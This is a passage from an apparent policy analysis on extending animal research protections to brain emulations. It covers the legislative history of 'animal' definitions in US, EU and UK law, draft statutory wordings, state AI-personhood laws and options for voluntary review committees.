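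A future mouse emulation could be different, depending on what it includes and what researchers do with it. A model of the visual cortex that processes video clips raises little concern, however accurate it is. The case for review is strong when a team plans to simulate injury in a whole-brain emulation that includes the chemistry of pain, and whose internal activity and behaviour both respond to injury and painkillers much as a living mouse's do. Sandberg's suggestion of leaving out the pain system would not help, since the team needs that system for its study. The biological theory is too uncertain for the team to decide alone that software can't feel pain, though the team may be right.

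None of the arguments supports a ban. A short study on an emulated mouse may well be better than the same study on living mice, even if there is a fair chance that the emulation suffers. Reviewers could start with the team's scientific claims, because the evidence that its emulation can replace mice in pain research is also much of the evidence that the emulation might feel pain.

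## How definitions of protected animals have changed before

Bringing emulated animals under these laws would mean changing a definition of "animal". Lawmakers and agencies have changed such definitions several times since 1966, but they have only added biological animals. The earlier changes give some idea of what another would take. Evidence that an animal can suffer has influenced them less than one might expect, especially in the United States.

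### From six kinds of animal to all warm-blooded ones

The first version of the Animal Welfare Act, in 1966, protected six kinds of animal: dogs, cats, nonhuman primates, guinea pigs, hamsters and rabbits. Public concern about stolen pets and mistreated dogs shaped the law more than research on pain did. In February of that year, *Life* magazine published photographs of a raid on a filthy dog dealer's compound in Maryland, along with the Humane Society's estimate that thieves had taken half of all missing pets. The House agriculture committee received more than 30,000 letters and cards, according to *Laboratory Animals*, Paulus-Jagric's legal history of the definition. The House passed the bill by 352 votes to 10, and the Senate passed it unanimously. A senator had introduced an early bill on the treatment of laboratory animals six years before. Some rival bills would have covered every vertebrate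 used in federally funded research, including mice.

Four years later, in the *Animal Welfare Act of 1970*, the U.S. Congress extended the definition to warm-blooded animals generally. It again relied more on sympathy than on science. The House Committee on Agriculture's *1970 Amendments to AWA, House Report No. 91-1651* (1970) describes the bill as continuing a commitment to "the ethic of kindness to dumb animals".

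According to the same report, the Secretary of Agriculture would be expected to add species as "available funds and manpower" allowed. The Department of Agriculture had not wanted to run the programme. In a letter about an earlier draft, its Under Secretary suggested that the federal health department do so instead.

### The exclusion of rats, mice and birds

On 24 December 1971, exactly a year after the amendment became law, the department issued a regulation that covered other warm-blooded animals but left out birds, rats and mice. Paulus-Jagric tried to find out why, but the published rule did not explain it, and the department had probably destroyed the 352 public comments in 1991. In 1989 the department narrowed the exclusion for rodents to rats and mice bred for research, so wild ones were covered.

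The department later gave cost as a main reason in *Animal Welfare; Petition for Rulemaking* (1999), issued by the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), the part of the department that enforces the Act. In 1990, APHIS had estimated that covering laboratory rats and mice would add 2,324 research sites to the 2,410 it already regulated. Inspecting the extra sites, including those that used birds, would have cost at least $3.5 million a year, about a third of its budget for this work. APHIS also argued that at least 90% of the rats, mice and birds used in research already had some oversight through the PHS Policy, voluntary accreditation or both.

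These are reasonable arguments about priorities, but they don't bear on whether a rat can suffer or is warm-blooded. In 1992 a federal judge ruled that the exclusion violated the Act. Two years later an appeals court threw the case out because the plaintiffs had no right to sue, although one of them was a psychobiologist who used rats and mice in her research.

A case about primates reopened the question in 1998, when the same appeals court accepted that seeing animals kept in inhumane conditions can be an injury that gives a person the right to sue. The Alternatives Research and Development Foundation, which funds non-animal methods, sued over the exclusion in March 1999, and in June 2000 a judge refused to dismiss the case. The department feared losing at trial and agreed, in a settlement filed on 25 September 2000, to regulate rats, mice and birds within a reasonable time.

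A coalition of biomedical research groups, medical schools and universities opposed the settlement. Eleven days after the filing, a clause appeared in a House spending bill that barred the department from using its money to change the definition of "animal". The clause became law on 28 October. *Science* magazine reported that the dean of a Mississippi medical centre had phoned Senator Thad Cochran and that Cochran had the clause inserted, though Paulus-Jagric found no official record of his involvement. The ban on starting work lasted a year, and the next spending law let the department start work on a rule but not finish it before September 2002.

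Before that could happen, Senator Jesse Helms proposed writing the exclusion of rats, mice and birds into the Act, warning that the new paperwork could cost researchers up to $280 million a year. President Bush signed the change into law on 13 May 2002 as part of a large farm bill, less than 20 months after the settlement. The same law ordered a study of what covering them would involve, including the cost. Nobody paid for the study, so the National Research Council never wrote it.

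This history should worry anyone hoping to protect emulations through the courts. The plaintiffs had a much easier case than advocates for emulations would, because nobody disputed that a rat is a warm-blooded animal. They effectively won, but organised opponents had the result overturned before it protected any rats.

### How many animals the exclusion leaves out

Estimates of the share left out range from just over half to more than 99%. In 1991 a federal court cited estimates that rats, mice and birds were the subjects of more than half of all animal experiments. The petition that APHIS published in 1999 used a better-known figure from the Office of Technology Assessment, then a research agency of Congress. The office estimated that laboratories had used at least 17 to 22 million animals in 1983, of which 12 to 15 million, or about 70%, were rats and mice.

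The highest estimate comes from Larry Carbone, a laboratory animal veterinarian, who in 2021 put the number of rats and mice at about 111 million a year, or 99.3% of all mammals in US laboratories. Carbone obtained records from 16 large institutions, where species covered by the Animal Welfare Act made up only 0.7% of the mammals. Facilities nationwide had reported using about 780,000 covered animals, so if the same share held everywhere, the total would be

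$$\frac{780{,}000}{0.007} \approx 111 \text{ million}$$

Research groups objected that this estimate was far too high, partly because large institutions may keep more mice for each rabbit or monkey than smaller ones do. The estimate is sensitive to the share of mammals that belong to covered species. If that share were 3% nationally, the total would be only 26 million. The Act would still exclude 97% of them, so the disagreement affects the number of animals much more than the proportion excluded.

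Better figures may come from NIH. Institutions with PHS funding currently report the average daily number of animals they house, which can be far below the number they use in a year. NIH's *Request for Information on Feasibility of Annual Reporting* (2026) asks whether they could instead report yearly totals by species and level of pain, which would be published online. Comments close on 21 December 2026. Companies that use only private money would still not have to report the mice they use.

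### Birds outside the laboratory

The old regulation had excluded all birds, but the Helms amendment excluded only birds bred for research. Although meant to limit the Act, the amendment therefore extended it to parrots in pet shops and birds in zoos. APHIS's *Animal Welfare; Definition of Animal* (2004) changed the regulation to match the amendment but postponed the standards for these birds.

The Department of Agriculture did not issue standards for these birds until 2023. The American Anti-Vivisection Society, an affiliate of the foundation that brought the 1999 lawsuit, and a bird welfare coalition had sued over the delay in 2018. In 2020 an appeals court let their claim of unreasonable delay proceed, and the department then agreed to a timetable. Inspection and licensing of new bird breeders began in 2024, according to USARK's *ALERT* (2025), a notice from a reptile keepers' association.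 By then these birds had been "animals" under the Act for more than two decades. A change in definition has little effect until an agency writes standards and pays people to enforce them.

### Octopuses and their relatives

The UK first protected an invertebrate under ASPA in 1993, seven years after Parliament passed the Act. Ministers used their power to extend it by order, and added only the common octopus, *Octopus vulgaris*, whose learning and nervous system biologists had studied for decades. Other octopuses, squid and cuttlefish stayed unprotected until January 2013, when the UK began applying the Directive.

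The EU's previous law, from 1986, covered only vertebrates. When the European Commission prepared to replace it, a scientific panel of the European Food Safety Authority reviewed the evidence and in 2005 recommended protecting both cephalopods and decapods. The Commission's 2008 proposal included both, but the final Directive of 2010 kept the cephalopods and dropped the decapods.

In the United States, Harvard's Animal Law & Policy Clinic and a coalition of 15 organisations and experts petitioned NIH in 2020 to add cephalopods to the PHS Policy's definition of an animal. Nineteen House members also pressed NIH in an October 2022 letter, supported by the Physicians Committee, an advocacy group that opposes animal experiments. Four senators wrote a month later. NIH published its proposal in September 2023.

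By then there was good evidence of pain in octopuses. In a 2021 study listed on NIH's cephalopod page, the biologist Robyn Crook injected octopuses in one arm with dilute acetic acid. They later avoided the chamber where they had been after the injection, and injured octopuses came to prefer a chamber where they had received a local anaesthetic. Pain researchers use the same kind of test on mice. Another paper on the NIH page, about octopuses' memory for what they touch, dates from 1966, the year of the first Animal Welfare Act.

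The proposed guidance did not change the definition of "animal", and its requirement for committee approval would not have applied to other invertebrates, such as fruit flies, as The Transmitter pointed out.

Scientific organisations were divided over OLAW's proposed guidance on cephalopods. The American Physiological Society agreed with it. FASEB, a federation of research societies, also agreed but wanted support for filling the gaps in knowledge of cephalopod biology and welfare (Charalambakis, 2023, *FASEB Supports NIH OLAW's Proposed Guidance for Cephalopod Care and Use*). COGR urged NIH to offer institutions approaches they might consider instead. In *UC Comments on NIH/OLAW's RFI on Proposed Guidance*, the University of California questioned whether OLAW had the authority to extend its principles.

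In November 2026 NIH put the guidance on hold, leaving review optional. Mike-DefendAnimals reports that OLAW had received 75 comments and still saw gaps in what scientists know about pain, euthanasia and the needs of each species. In August NIH was funding just 13 projects on live cephalopods, 11 of them active. Six years after the petition, NIH has not adopted even guidance for this small field.

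### Crabs, lobsters and the LSE review

The UK reconsidered the legal status of decapods after Brexit. The EU's founding treaties recognise animals as sentient beings whose welfare governments must consider, and this duty lapsed when the UK left. In May 2021 the government introduced a bill to replace this duty, but it covered only vertebrates. Campaigners wanted crabs and lobsters included, and the government had already commissioned a team at the London School of Economics (LSE), led by Jonathan Birch, to review the evidence on decapods and cephalopods.

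The team examined more than 300 studies and assessed each group of animals against eight criteria:

1. The animal has nociceptors, receptors that respond to harmful stimuli.
2. It has brain regions that combine information from different senses.
3. Nerve pathways connect the nociceptors to those regions.
4. Painkillers, anaesthetics or similar chemicals in its own body change its response to harm.
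5. It trades off avoiding harm against gaining a reward.
6. It protects itself flexibly when injured, for instance by tending a wound.
7. It learns to associate harm with other things, beyond simply getting used to a stimulus or becoming more sensitive to it.
8. It values painkillers or anaesthetics when injured.

The team also rated its confidence on each criterion, based on the available studies. High confidence on seven or more criteria counted as very strong evidence of sentience, five or six as strong, and three or four as substantial. Octopuses met seven, true crabs met five, and lobsters and crayfish met three. Few scientists had studied some shrimps, so there was much less evidence about them. The team still recommended protecting all decapods because it thought a lack of studies should not count against an animal.

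When the review came out in November 2021, the government announced that it would add decapods and cephalopods to the bill, which became law as the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act in April 2022. This is the clearest case of evidence changing a definition. The government said that the change would not directly affect fishing or restaurants, because the Act only concerns how ministers consider animal welfare when making policy. ASPA still does not cover decapods, and adding them would restrict how laboratories use them.

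### The bill to add cold-blooded animals

The *Cold-blooded Animal Research and Exhibition Act* (H.R. 2976), a bill now before the U.S. Congress, would extend the Animal Welfare Act to any "cold-blooded animal (including a reptile, amphibian, cephalopod, or fish)". Representative Betty McCollum, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced it on 21 April 2025, after an earlier version lapsed at the end of the previous Congress.

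The bill's immediate cause seems to have been a controversy over aquariums. In April 2024 McCollum asked the Department of Agriculture to investigate SeaQuest, a company with an aquarium in Minnesota (Office of Congresswoman Betty McCollum, *Animal Rights*). *CARE Act Will Not Improve Care for Animals* (Gagne, 2024), which opposes the bill, ties it to that controversy. The bill would affect laboratories much more than aquariums. Rise for Animals estimates that it would cover at least tens of millions more research animals, mainly fish.

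Among emulation projects, the bill would mainly affect those that use zebrafish. A private company that buys zebrafish and records from their brains does not need committee approval now, but generally would under the bill. A company doing the same with laboratory mice would still not need approval, because the bill keeps the 2002 exclusion.

It is less clear whether the definition would cover living fruit flies. They are cold-blooded, and "including" normally introduces examples rather than a complete list, so a court could read the definition to cover them. However, the examples are all vertebrates or cephalopods, and the section's heading mentions only reptiles and fish, so Congress may not have meant to regulate every laboratory that keeps flies. The bill would also let the Secretary cover "such other animal" as laboratories use, dropping the present limit to warm-blooded species. That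 would remove one obstacle to covering emulations, but an emulation would still have to be an animal.

The bill is unlikely to get that far soon. By mid-2026 it was still in the House agriculture committee without a vote, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 2976 (119th) Bill Overview*. Unless it passes before this Congress ends in early January 2027, someone will have to introduce it again.

### What this suggests for emulated animals

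The changes differed a great deal in what drove them and how long they took.

| Change | Main driver | Legal instrument | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: six kinds of animal, 1966 | Anger over stolen pets | Statute | 6 years from an early Senate bill |
| US: other warm-blooded animals, 1970 | Concern for animals in general | Statute | 4 years from the first Act |
| US: rats, mice and birds excluded, 1971 | Probably cost | Regulation | 1 year from the 1970 Act |
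| US: exclusion written into the Act, 2002 | Lobbying by research groups | Statute | Under 20 months from the settlement |
| US: standards for other birds, 2023 | Lawsuit over delay | Regulation | Almost 21 years from the 2002 change |
| UK: common octopus, 1993 | Evidence on one species | Ministerial order | 7 years from ASPA |
| EU: cephalopods, 2010 | Scientific review | Directive | 5 years from the review |
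| UK: decapods and cephalopods in the Sentience Act, 2022 | Scientific review and campaigning | Statute | 5 months from the review |
| US: NIH guidance on cephalopods | Evidence, petition and letters from Congress | Agency guidance | On hold 6 years after the petition |
| US: cold-blooded animals, H.R. 2976 | Aquarium controversy and campaigning | Statute | Still in committee 2 years after the first bill |

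Congress didn't need a scientific review to protect dogs or monkeys, because hardly anyone doubted that they could suffer. Cephalopods and decapods needed one, and emulations would too, since far more people doubt that software can feel anything. The LSE criteria would need changes first. A mouse emulation with accurate wiring would meet the first three almost automatically, because its makers would have copied the receptors, brain regions and connections from a mouse. This would show that the copy is good, but not that it feels pain. Meeting the behavioural criteria would be similarly weak evidence if the makers had adjusted the program until it behaved like a mouse.

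Mice are probably still excluded because of cost, despite strong evidence that they suffer. By the time anyone tried to protect them, thousands of laboratories depended on mice, and organisations represented those laboratories. Very few laboratories run brain emulations, so a narrow rule adopted now would face less opposition than one adopted after drug companies came to rely on emulated mice. Adopting it now might still be difficult, as the 13 cephalopod projects show.

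Emulations are also harder to classify than the animals affected by these changes. Each change applied to a group of organisms, so once the law covers lobsters, an inspector can recognise one without testing whether it feels pain. Programs don't belong to species, and two models both called "mouse" might have almost nothing else in common.

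## Drafting a legal amendment

An amendment to protect emulated animals would have to define the kind of program it covers. A legislature can protect lobsters by naming them, but if it named "mice", a company would not know which of its programs the law covered. A few words in the definition could extend the law from one mouse emulation to every chatbot.

### Who can change each definition

Only Congress could bring emulations under the Animal Welfare Act, because the Secretary of Agriculture can't extend it beyond warm-blooded animals. Congress would have to change the definition of a research facility as well as the definition of "animal". The U.S. Code requires an animal care committee only at research facilities that use live animals, and a company that runs emulations built from published data might use none.

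Other parts of the Act would then apply more widely than Congress probably intended. A company selling copies of an emulated hamster could need a dealer's licence, and a website that charged people to watch the hamster might count as an exhibitor, like a zoo.

The Public Health Service can change its own policy, but only within the limits of the 1985 statute, *Animals in research* (42 U.S.C. § 289d). Under the statute, guidelines on the treatment of animals can't "prescribe methods of research", so NIH probably could not use them to make a team leave the pain system out of its emulation. NIH also could not make a company publish trade secrets, which might include most of its code. A court might reject a new definition, so a separate grant condition would be safer.

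The European Commission can update parts of the EU Directive through delegated acts, which take effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of national ministers objects. Article 50 limits this power to Annexes I and III to VIII, excluding part of Annex VIII. These annexes deal with technical matters such as cage sizes, methods of killing and staff training. Annex I lists species, including the mouse and the zebrafish, but it only determines which animals laboratories must obtain from purpose-bred stock, so adding emulated animals to it would not bring them under the Directive.

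Only the EU legislature can change the Directive's scope, which is set out in Article 1. The Commission would have to propose an amendment, and the Parliament and the Council would have to adopt it. The Commission could start with the periodic reviews of the three Rs under Article 58, which consider new technology and new knowledge of animal welfare. The legal basis could be a problem, because the EU adopted the Directive under its power to regulate the internal market, on the grounds that differences between national laws could hinder trade. That argument would be weak for emulations until member states start regulating them differently.

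In the UK, the change would need an Act of Parliament, because the *Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986* lets ministers add only invertebrate animals by order. *The Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 Amendment Regulations 2012* (2012) added "and any living cephalopod" to the main definition without a new Act, but ministers made those regulations under a power to implement EU law, and that power ended with Brexit. Parliament could either add emulations to the definition or give ministers a power to add them by order.

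### Three draft wordings

The arguments for protection support reviewing a future mouse emulation that reproduces pain, but not today's fly models. A good wording would therefore cover only the fourth of these cases:

1. Eon Systems' virtual fly, whose brain model uses a connectome.
2. A game demonstration that uses fly wiring, such as the Doom project.
3. The MICrONS project's model of mouse vision, trained on recordings from living mice.
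4. A future emulation of a whole mouse brain in a virtual body, including the chemistry of pain.
5. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, which learns mainly from text.

The wordings below are illustrations and don't come from any bill.

- Emulation clause: add "or an emulation of such an animal" to the existing definition.
- Suffering test: protect "any living or artificial system for which there is substantial scientific evidence of a capacity to suffer".
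- Designation power: "The Secretary may designate a class of animal emulations for protection if, after published advice from an independent scientific committee, the Secretary finds a realistic possibility that emulations in that class can suffer."

**The emulation clause** is the shortest, but it would work badly in the Animal Welfare Act. If Congress put the clause after the list of exclusions, "such an animal" would leave out mice bred for research, so the Act would cover emulated hamsters but not emulated laboratory mice. If Congress put it before the exclusions, the Act might protect emulated laboratory mice but not living ones. Congress could avoid both results only by naming emulated mice or by repealing the exclusion, which research groups fought hard to get.

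The clause would work better in the PHS Policy, the Directive and ASPA, which already protect mice. It would leave out both fly projects because none of these laws covers flies. A later change to a law's list of animals would automatically change which emulations the law covers. If Congress passed H.R. 2976 and a court read "cold-blooded animal" to include flies, an Animal Welfare Act with this clause could cover Eon's fly.

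The clause also needs to define "emulation". In ordinary English the word can mean any imitation, which might include the model of mouse vision that its makers call a digital twin. The law should expressly adopt the stricter scientific meaning, which would exclude that model. It should also require emulation of the whole brain, because otherwise a detailed model of a small piece of cortex could qualify.

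Legislators would have to decide how detailed a simulation must be to count as an emulation. A 2008 roadmap for brain emulation considered eleven levels of detail, from tracking individual molecules to describing a whole population of neurons with one equation. Modellers also choose how finely to divide time and how precisely to store each number. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, explain that most of these choices are matters of degree and can interact, so there is no obvious point at which a simulation becomes an emulation. They propose measuring fidelity by how closely the model's behaviour matches that of the original individual or of a typical brain, and want legal and ethical standards to recommend a minimum set of tests.

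Standard tests would make the clause easier to apply, but they would have to measure the model's internal activity as well as its behaviour. The law should require a team to get approval before it starts testing for pain, because finding out whether a mouse emulation reproduces pain involves simulating an injury and watching the response. If the law required review only after a model had passed the tests, some of the runs that most need review would not get it.

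**The suffering test** avoids these problems because it doesn't depend on how the system was built. It would also cover an artificial animal that could suffer but was not copied from a real one. But it would apply to living animals too. Given the findings of the LSE review, an amendment meant for software could bring crabs, lobsters and possibly some insects under animal research law. That might be good for those animals, but Congress has not even protected laboratory rats, so it would probably reject the amendment.

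Applying the test to language models could start a much larger dispute. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that no current AI system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory. It also cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 25 to 30% chance that AI systems will have some form of inner experience within a decade. In April 2026 a team at the AI company Anthropic described emotion-like representations that influence its model's behaviour, but cautioned that these don't show whether the model feels anything.

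None of this is substantial evidence of suffering, but an advocate could use it to bring a case, and better evidence may come. If a language model qualified, a law intended for a few neuroscience laboratories would apply to products that a great many people use every day. Including the model would not be a moral mistake if it really could suffer, but animal care committees, with their vets and cage inspections, would be the wrong bodies to oversee it.

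The suffering test would also make a laboratory decide whether the law covers its own program before anyone has agreed on the evidence. A company with a mouse emulation would have an incentive to conclude that the evidence was insufficient, and two committees could honestly disagree.

The designation power would be the best choice. Laboratories would know whether the law covered them, and language models would fall outside it because they are not emulations of animals. The authority would need to find only a realistic possibility of suffering, the standard Birch uses for sentience candidates. In the United States, an express grant of discretion would also be easier to defend after *Loper Bright* than a new reading of "animal".

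The main weakness of a designation power is that it protects nothing until someone uses it. NIH still hasn't adopted its guidance on cephalopods, and ministers have not used their existing power to add crabs to ASPA. To help prevent such delays, the law could require the Secretary to accept or reject the committee's advice within six months and publish the reasons. The Regulatory Review suggests a similar requirement for state laws that deny AI consciousness. Legislators would have to review those laws if a body such as the National Academies found that scientific understanding had materially changed. Even with a deadline, Congress could block a designation by withholding the money to carry it out, as it did with rats and mice in 2000.

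The authority should designate a class by its features rather than by product name, because a company could otherwise avoid the rules by releasing a new version. A class might be whole-brain emulations of mammals that model the cells and chemistry involved in pain and pass agreed tests of other functions. Reviewers could then apply the rules before anyone simulated an injury.

The table shows whether each wording would cover each case, followed by its main errors.

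| Case | Emulation clause | Suffering test | Designation power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eon's virtual fly | No | Probably not | No |
| Game demonstration with fly wiring | No | Probably not | No |
| Model trained on mouse visual recordings | Possibly, if "emulation" has no definition | Probably not | No |
| Future embodied mouse emulation | Yes, but doubtful under the Animal Welfare Act | Probably, after a dispute over evidence | Only after designation |
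| Language model | No | Possibly | No |
| **Wrongly includes** | Some partial models of protected animals | Possibly language models, and living animals the drafters did not intend | Little, unless the authority defines a class too broadly |
| **Wrongly omits** | Emulated laboratory mice under one reading of the Animal Welfare Act, and any future fly emulation that can suffer | A mouse emulation whose maker wins the dispute | Any emulation that the authority has not yet considered |

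### Amending an animal statute or passing a new one

An amendment to an existing statute could use the committees, inspectors and penalties already in place. But such statutes use the word "animal" in many provisions, some of which would produce strange results if the word included programs.

If the law treated emulations as live animals, the worst effect would be on the Directive's duty to replace live animals where possible. A laboratory that switched from mice to an emulation would no longer count as having replaced its animals, and an authority would lose one of its main reasons to prefer the switch. An amendment should state that an emulation still counts as a replacement for a living animal, even if it needs review of its own.

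Other provisions would need attention too. Article 12 requires procedures to take place in a user's establishment unless the authority grants an exemption, but an emulation might run on rented computers in several countries. Article 16 restricts the reuse of an animal after a severe procedure, but a team that restored an emulation to its state before a painful run could argue that the emulation had recovered completely, or that it was a different animal.

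Chomanski's objections concern the Animal Welfare Act in particular. Chomanski argues that whether it is acceptable to create an emulation depends largely on how people can be expected to use their power over it. Special protection would be unnecessary if everyone acted justly, but the people who write and enforce the rules are often as self-interested as the scientists, so a protective law may not work as intended.

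Chomanski warns that legislators could exclude some emulations from the Act, as they have excluded laboratory rats and mice. Chomanski also notes that the Act is weakly enforced and cites the legal scholar Justin Marceau's argument that the Act harms animals, so it is unclear whether extending it would help.

The objection about exclusions is the most convincing, but it doesn't apply to the PHS Policy, the Directive or ASPA, all of which cover laboratory mice. Weak enforcement could affect any law, and software may be harder to inspect than a cage because a laboratory can copy it and run it elsewhere. A statute could require laboratories to keep tamper-resistant records of the emulations they run. The claim that the Act harms animals is harder to assess. It might apply to emulations if, for example, a company deflected criticism by pointing to its compliance with weak rules. That is a reason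 to write better rules rather than leave emulations unregulated.

A separate statute would avoid many of these problems. It could cover companies as well as federally funded laboratories, define its own terms, and allow quicker review for an emulation than for the same experiment on living mice. Nobody would have to agree that a program is an animal. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems* (2025) cites an essay by Judge Katherine Forrest, who suggests that a sentient AI might call for rights like those of humans or protections like those of animals. A statute could provide the animal-like protections without the human-like rights.

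A new statute would need its own regulator and funding, and legislators may see little reason to spend time on it when hardly any laboratories emulate animals yet. They could reduce the cost by letting universities use their existing animal care committees and requiring companies to use an independent one.

In the United States, a short separate statute with a power to designate which emulations are protected looks better than an amendment to the Animal Welfare Act, mainly because that Act excludes mice bred for research. In the UK, Parliament could more simply add such a power to ASPA, which already protects mice whoever pays for the research. The amendment would also have to let ministers adapt the rest of ASPA, since its licensing and killing rules for living mice would not fit programs.

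Neither approach deals with laboratories that move abroad. In a footnote, Chomanski raises the possibility of a "race to the bottom", in which jurisdictions narrow their definitions of abuse to attract emulation research, and admits to not knowing how to prevent it. An emulation is much easier to move abroad than a mouse colony. A funder could require review wherever its grantees run their emulations, but that would not affect a company using its own money.

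### Letting outsiders sue

Chomanski prefers solutions that give people a selfish reason to protect emulations. Emulated humans might earn money and pay competing agencies to protect them, or move to countries that treated them well. An emulated mouse couldn't do either, because it can't sign a contract or explain what it wants. Chomanski suggests letting other people sue on its behalf and keep some of the damages. This would give them a financial reason to look for abuse, and the threat of a lawsuit would deter it.

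US law already allows something similar under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue a company for defrauding the federal government and usually keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. The Supreme Court has held that the person can sue without having been harmed personally. Congress could use this model for emulations, which would avoid the problem that stopped the early lawsuits over rats and mice. The money would have to be owed to the government, for instance as a penalty for running an emulation without approval.

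Chomanski concedes that plaintiffs would have a perverse incentive because they would profit from abuse. If the payment grew with the number of painful runs, an employee who discovered them could earn more by waiting a month to report them. Chomanski suggests that laboratories' liability insurers might limit such temptations, which is plausible because an insurer would want to inspect a laboratory before covering it. A simpler precaution would be to pay a fixed reward for each case and nothing to anyone who took part in the abuse or delayed reporting it.

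Lawsuits would work best alongside review, because a court could easily decide whether a laboratory had obtained the required approval but would struggle to decide whether an emulated mouse had suffered.

### State laws on AI personhood and sentience

Several US states have moved in the opposite direction, passing or proposing laws that deny AI systems legal personhood or declare that they can't be sentient. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts bills in 12 states since 2022, of which four had become law by 1 September 2026.

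The early laws were mainly a reaction to campaigns for the rights of rivers and animals, with AI almost an afterthought. Liebman, in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, considers such a backlash virtually inevitable as these campaigns continue. Newer bills focus on AI. Some sponsors cite the religious belief that only humans are made in God's image, while others want to stop companies from blaming their software for accidents. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) describes a proposal that would also prevent people from using AI to avoid criminal liability.

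| State | Law or bill | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Denies personhood to AI, animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects | Law since 2022 |
| North Dakota | Denies personhood to AI | Law since 2023 |
| Utah | Denies personhood to AI, animals, land, weather and other listed things | Law since May 2024 |
| Tennessee | Excludes AI and software from the legal meaning of "person" | Law since April 2026 |
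| Oklahoma | Denies AI personhood | Passed the House 94 to 2 in March 2026, but not law by September |
| Ohio | Would deny AI personhood and declare it non-sentient | In a House committee in April 2026 |
| Missouri | Would deny AI personhood and declare it non-sentient | Not law by September 2026 |
| Wisconsin | Would have denied AI legal rights, including marriage, and declared it non-sentient | Did not become law |
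| Washington and South Carolina | Would deny personhood to the same categories as Utah | Not law by September 2026 |
| Kentucky | Would deny AI personhood | Proposal announced in September 2026 |

The enacted laws would almost certainly deny personhood to an emulated mouse. Tennessee's is the clearest. According to FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025), it excludes AI, computer algorithms, software programs and any type of machine from the definition of "person". Arguing that the emulation is a real mouse and not AI would not help in Utah, because the Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) denies personhood to both AI and nonhuman animals.

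These laws would not prevent a state from protecting emulations against cruelty. AGORA's *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* quotes the law's definition of legal personhood as the legal rights and obligations of an individual or other person. A dog has no such status in Utah, but torturing one is still a crime there, because a welfare law can impose duties on people without giving the animal rights. The bans do affect Chomanski's proposal. A Utah court could not treat the emulation as the plaintiff, so the law would have to give the claim to the outsider or the state.

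Utah's law may not survive in its present form. The Nonhuman Rights Project (2025), which seeks legal rights for animals, has sued to overturn it, arguing that it takes away the courts' power to develop the law. The case was still pending in June 2026, according to The Regulatory Review.

Declarations that AI is non-sentient could cause more difficulty. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* defines AI partly by its ability to simulate "humanlike cognitive functions, including learning or problem solving". Eon's fly, which can't form long-term memories, probably doesn't meet that definition. A mouse emulation that learned which chamber brought relief from pain might meet it, though its maker could argue that a mouse's learning is not humanlike. The more fully an emulation reproduced a mouse's mind, the more likely it would be to count as AI, and therefore as non-sentient, under the bill.

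Ohio's declaration would conflict directly with a state law based on the suffering test or the designation power, since both depend on evidence that a system might suffer. The legislature would have to exempt emulated animals from the declaration. A federal statute would avoid this problem because federal law prevails over conflicting state law.

A declaration of this kind would not stop an Ohio university from reviewing emulations voluntarily, but it might discourage the university from doing so. The Regulatory Review compares these bills with a 1996 law that barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention from using certain funds to promote gun control. That law did not ban research on gun violence, yet funding for the research fell by 96%. The comparison is imperfect, since the state bills don't restrict research money, but a cautious university might still hesitate to review emulations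 for suffering that its state had declared impossible.

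## Setting up voluntary review

A university, funder or company can start reviewing emulations without waiting for a change in the law, but most bodies with the power to stop a project lack the knowledge or the independence to judge it.

| Body | Power over a project | What it knows | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing IACUC | Can stop work at its institution, if the institution widens its remit | Pain, anaesthesia and killing in real animals | Members who understand brain models |
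| Separate committee | Whatever power its founders give it | Whatever they recruit for | Staff, experience and a steady supply of cases |
| Funder | Can withhold money before work starts | Can recruit reviewers for each proposal | Any hold over work that others pay for |
| Journal | Can refuse to publish | Has peer reviewers in the field | Any direct control before the runs are over |
| Company board | Can stop anything the company does | The details of the project | Independence |
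| Data provider | Can set terms for data it has not yet released | How the data were made and where they are weak | A way to check what users do |

### Using the committees that exist

The quickest option is to expand what an animal care committee reviews. Brown University makes its IACUC responsible for all research and teaching with vertebrates and cephalopods, although federal rules don't require review of cephalopods (*Animal Research*). A university could add certain emulations in the same way.

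Reviewing software would be a bigger change for committee members than reviewing octopus research. A veterinarian who can recognise pain in a mouse may not be able to tell whether a model's neurons behave realistically. US law doesn't require members to have expertise in the research they review or in methods that could replace animals, according to *Institutional animal care and use committees*. Many committees are also busy. *Improvement plans on the operation of the Institutional Animal Care and Use*, a survey of Korean institutions, found that most of the committees reviewed 200 to 300 new protocols a year. The one at Seoul National University reviewed about 1,000, with 15 members and nine extra reviewers. Reviewing programs that probably feel nothing would leave less time for protecting living animals, so an IACUC should bring in a modeller for the rare emulation that needs review and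 not review the rest.

A company could set up its own committee. Neuralink, which tests its brain implants on animals, needs an IACUC under the Animal Welfare Act and chose to staff it mainly with employees. Two of the ten voting members come from outside the company. Neuralink's *The Role of the Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee* (2023) argues that an outside contractor may not understand the research and may approve protocols to win repeat business. Members must withdraw from reviewing a protocol that names them, but they can review protocols while owning shares in the company, as every full-time employee does.

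If everyone who worked on a project at a small emulation company withdrew from its review, there might be nobody left with the expertise to review it. Eon Systems, for example, credits its virtual fly to a team of five. A company of that size would need outside reviewers.

Journals can push researchers to seek review, even though they come in late in the process. *Establishing the first institutional animal care and use committee in Egypt* reports that the committee's meetings at first lasted about an hour and covered one or two protocols, but grew to between three and five hours because researchers needed its approval to publish in international journals. Neuroscience journals could ask for a review statement with any paper on research that simulates pain in a whole-brain emulation. This would not affect a company that announces its results in a video instead of a journal.

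### Stem cell committees and Stanford's funding rule

Universities have previously created a new kind of research committee without a law requiring it. In 2005 the National Academies published guidelines for human embryonic stem cell research, which they last updated in 2010. The National Academies' *Oversight and Governance* (2021) describes the oversight committees that the guidelines recommend. The committees should include experts in stem cells, developmental and molecular biology, assisted reproduction, and law and ethics, as well as a member of the public with no tie to the institution. California and New York later made this oversight mandatory for state-funded stem cell research.

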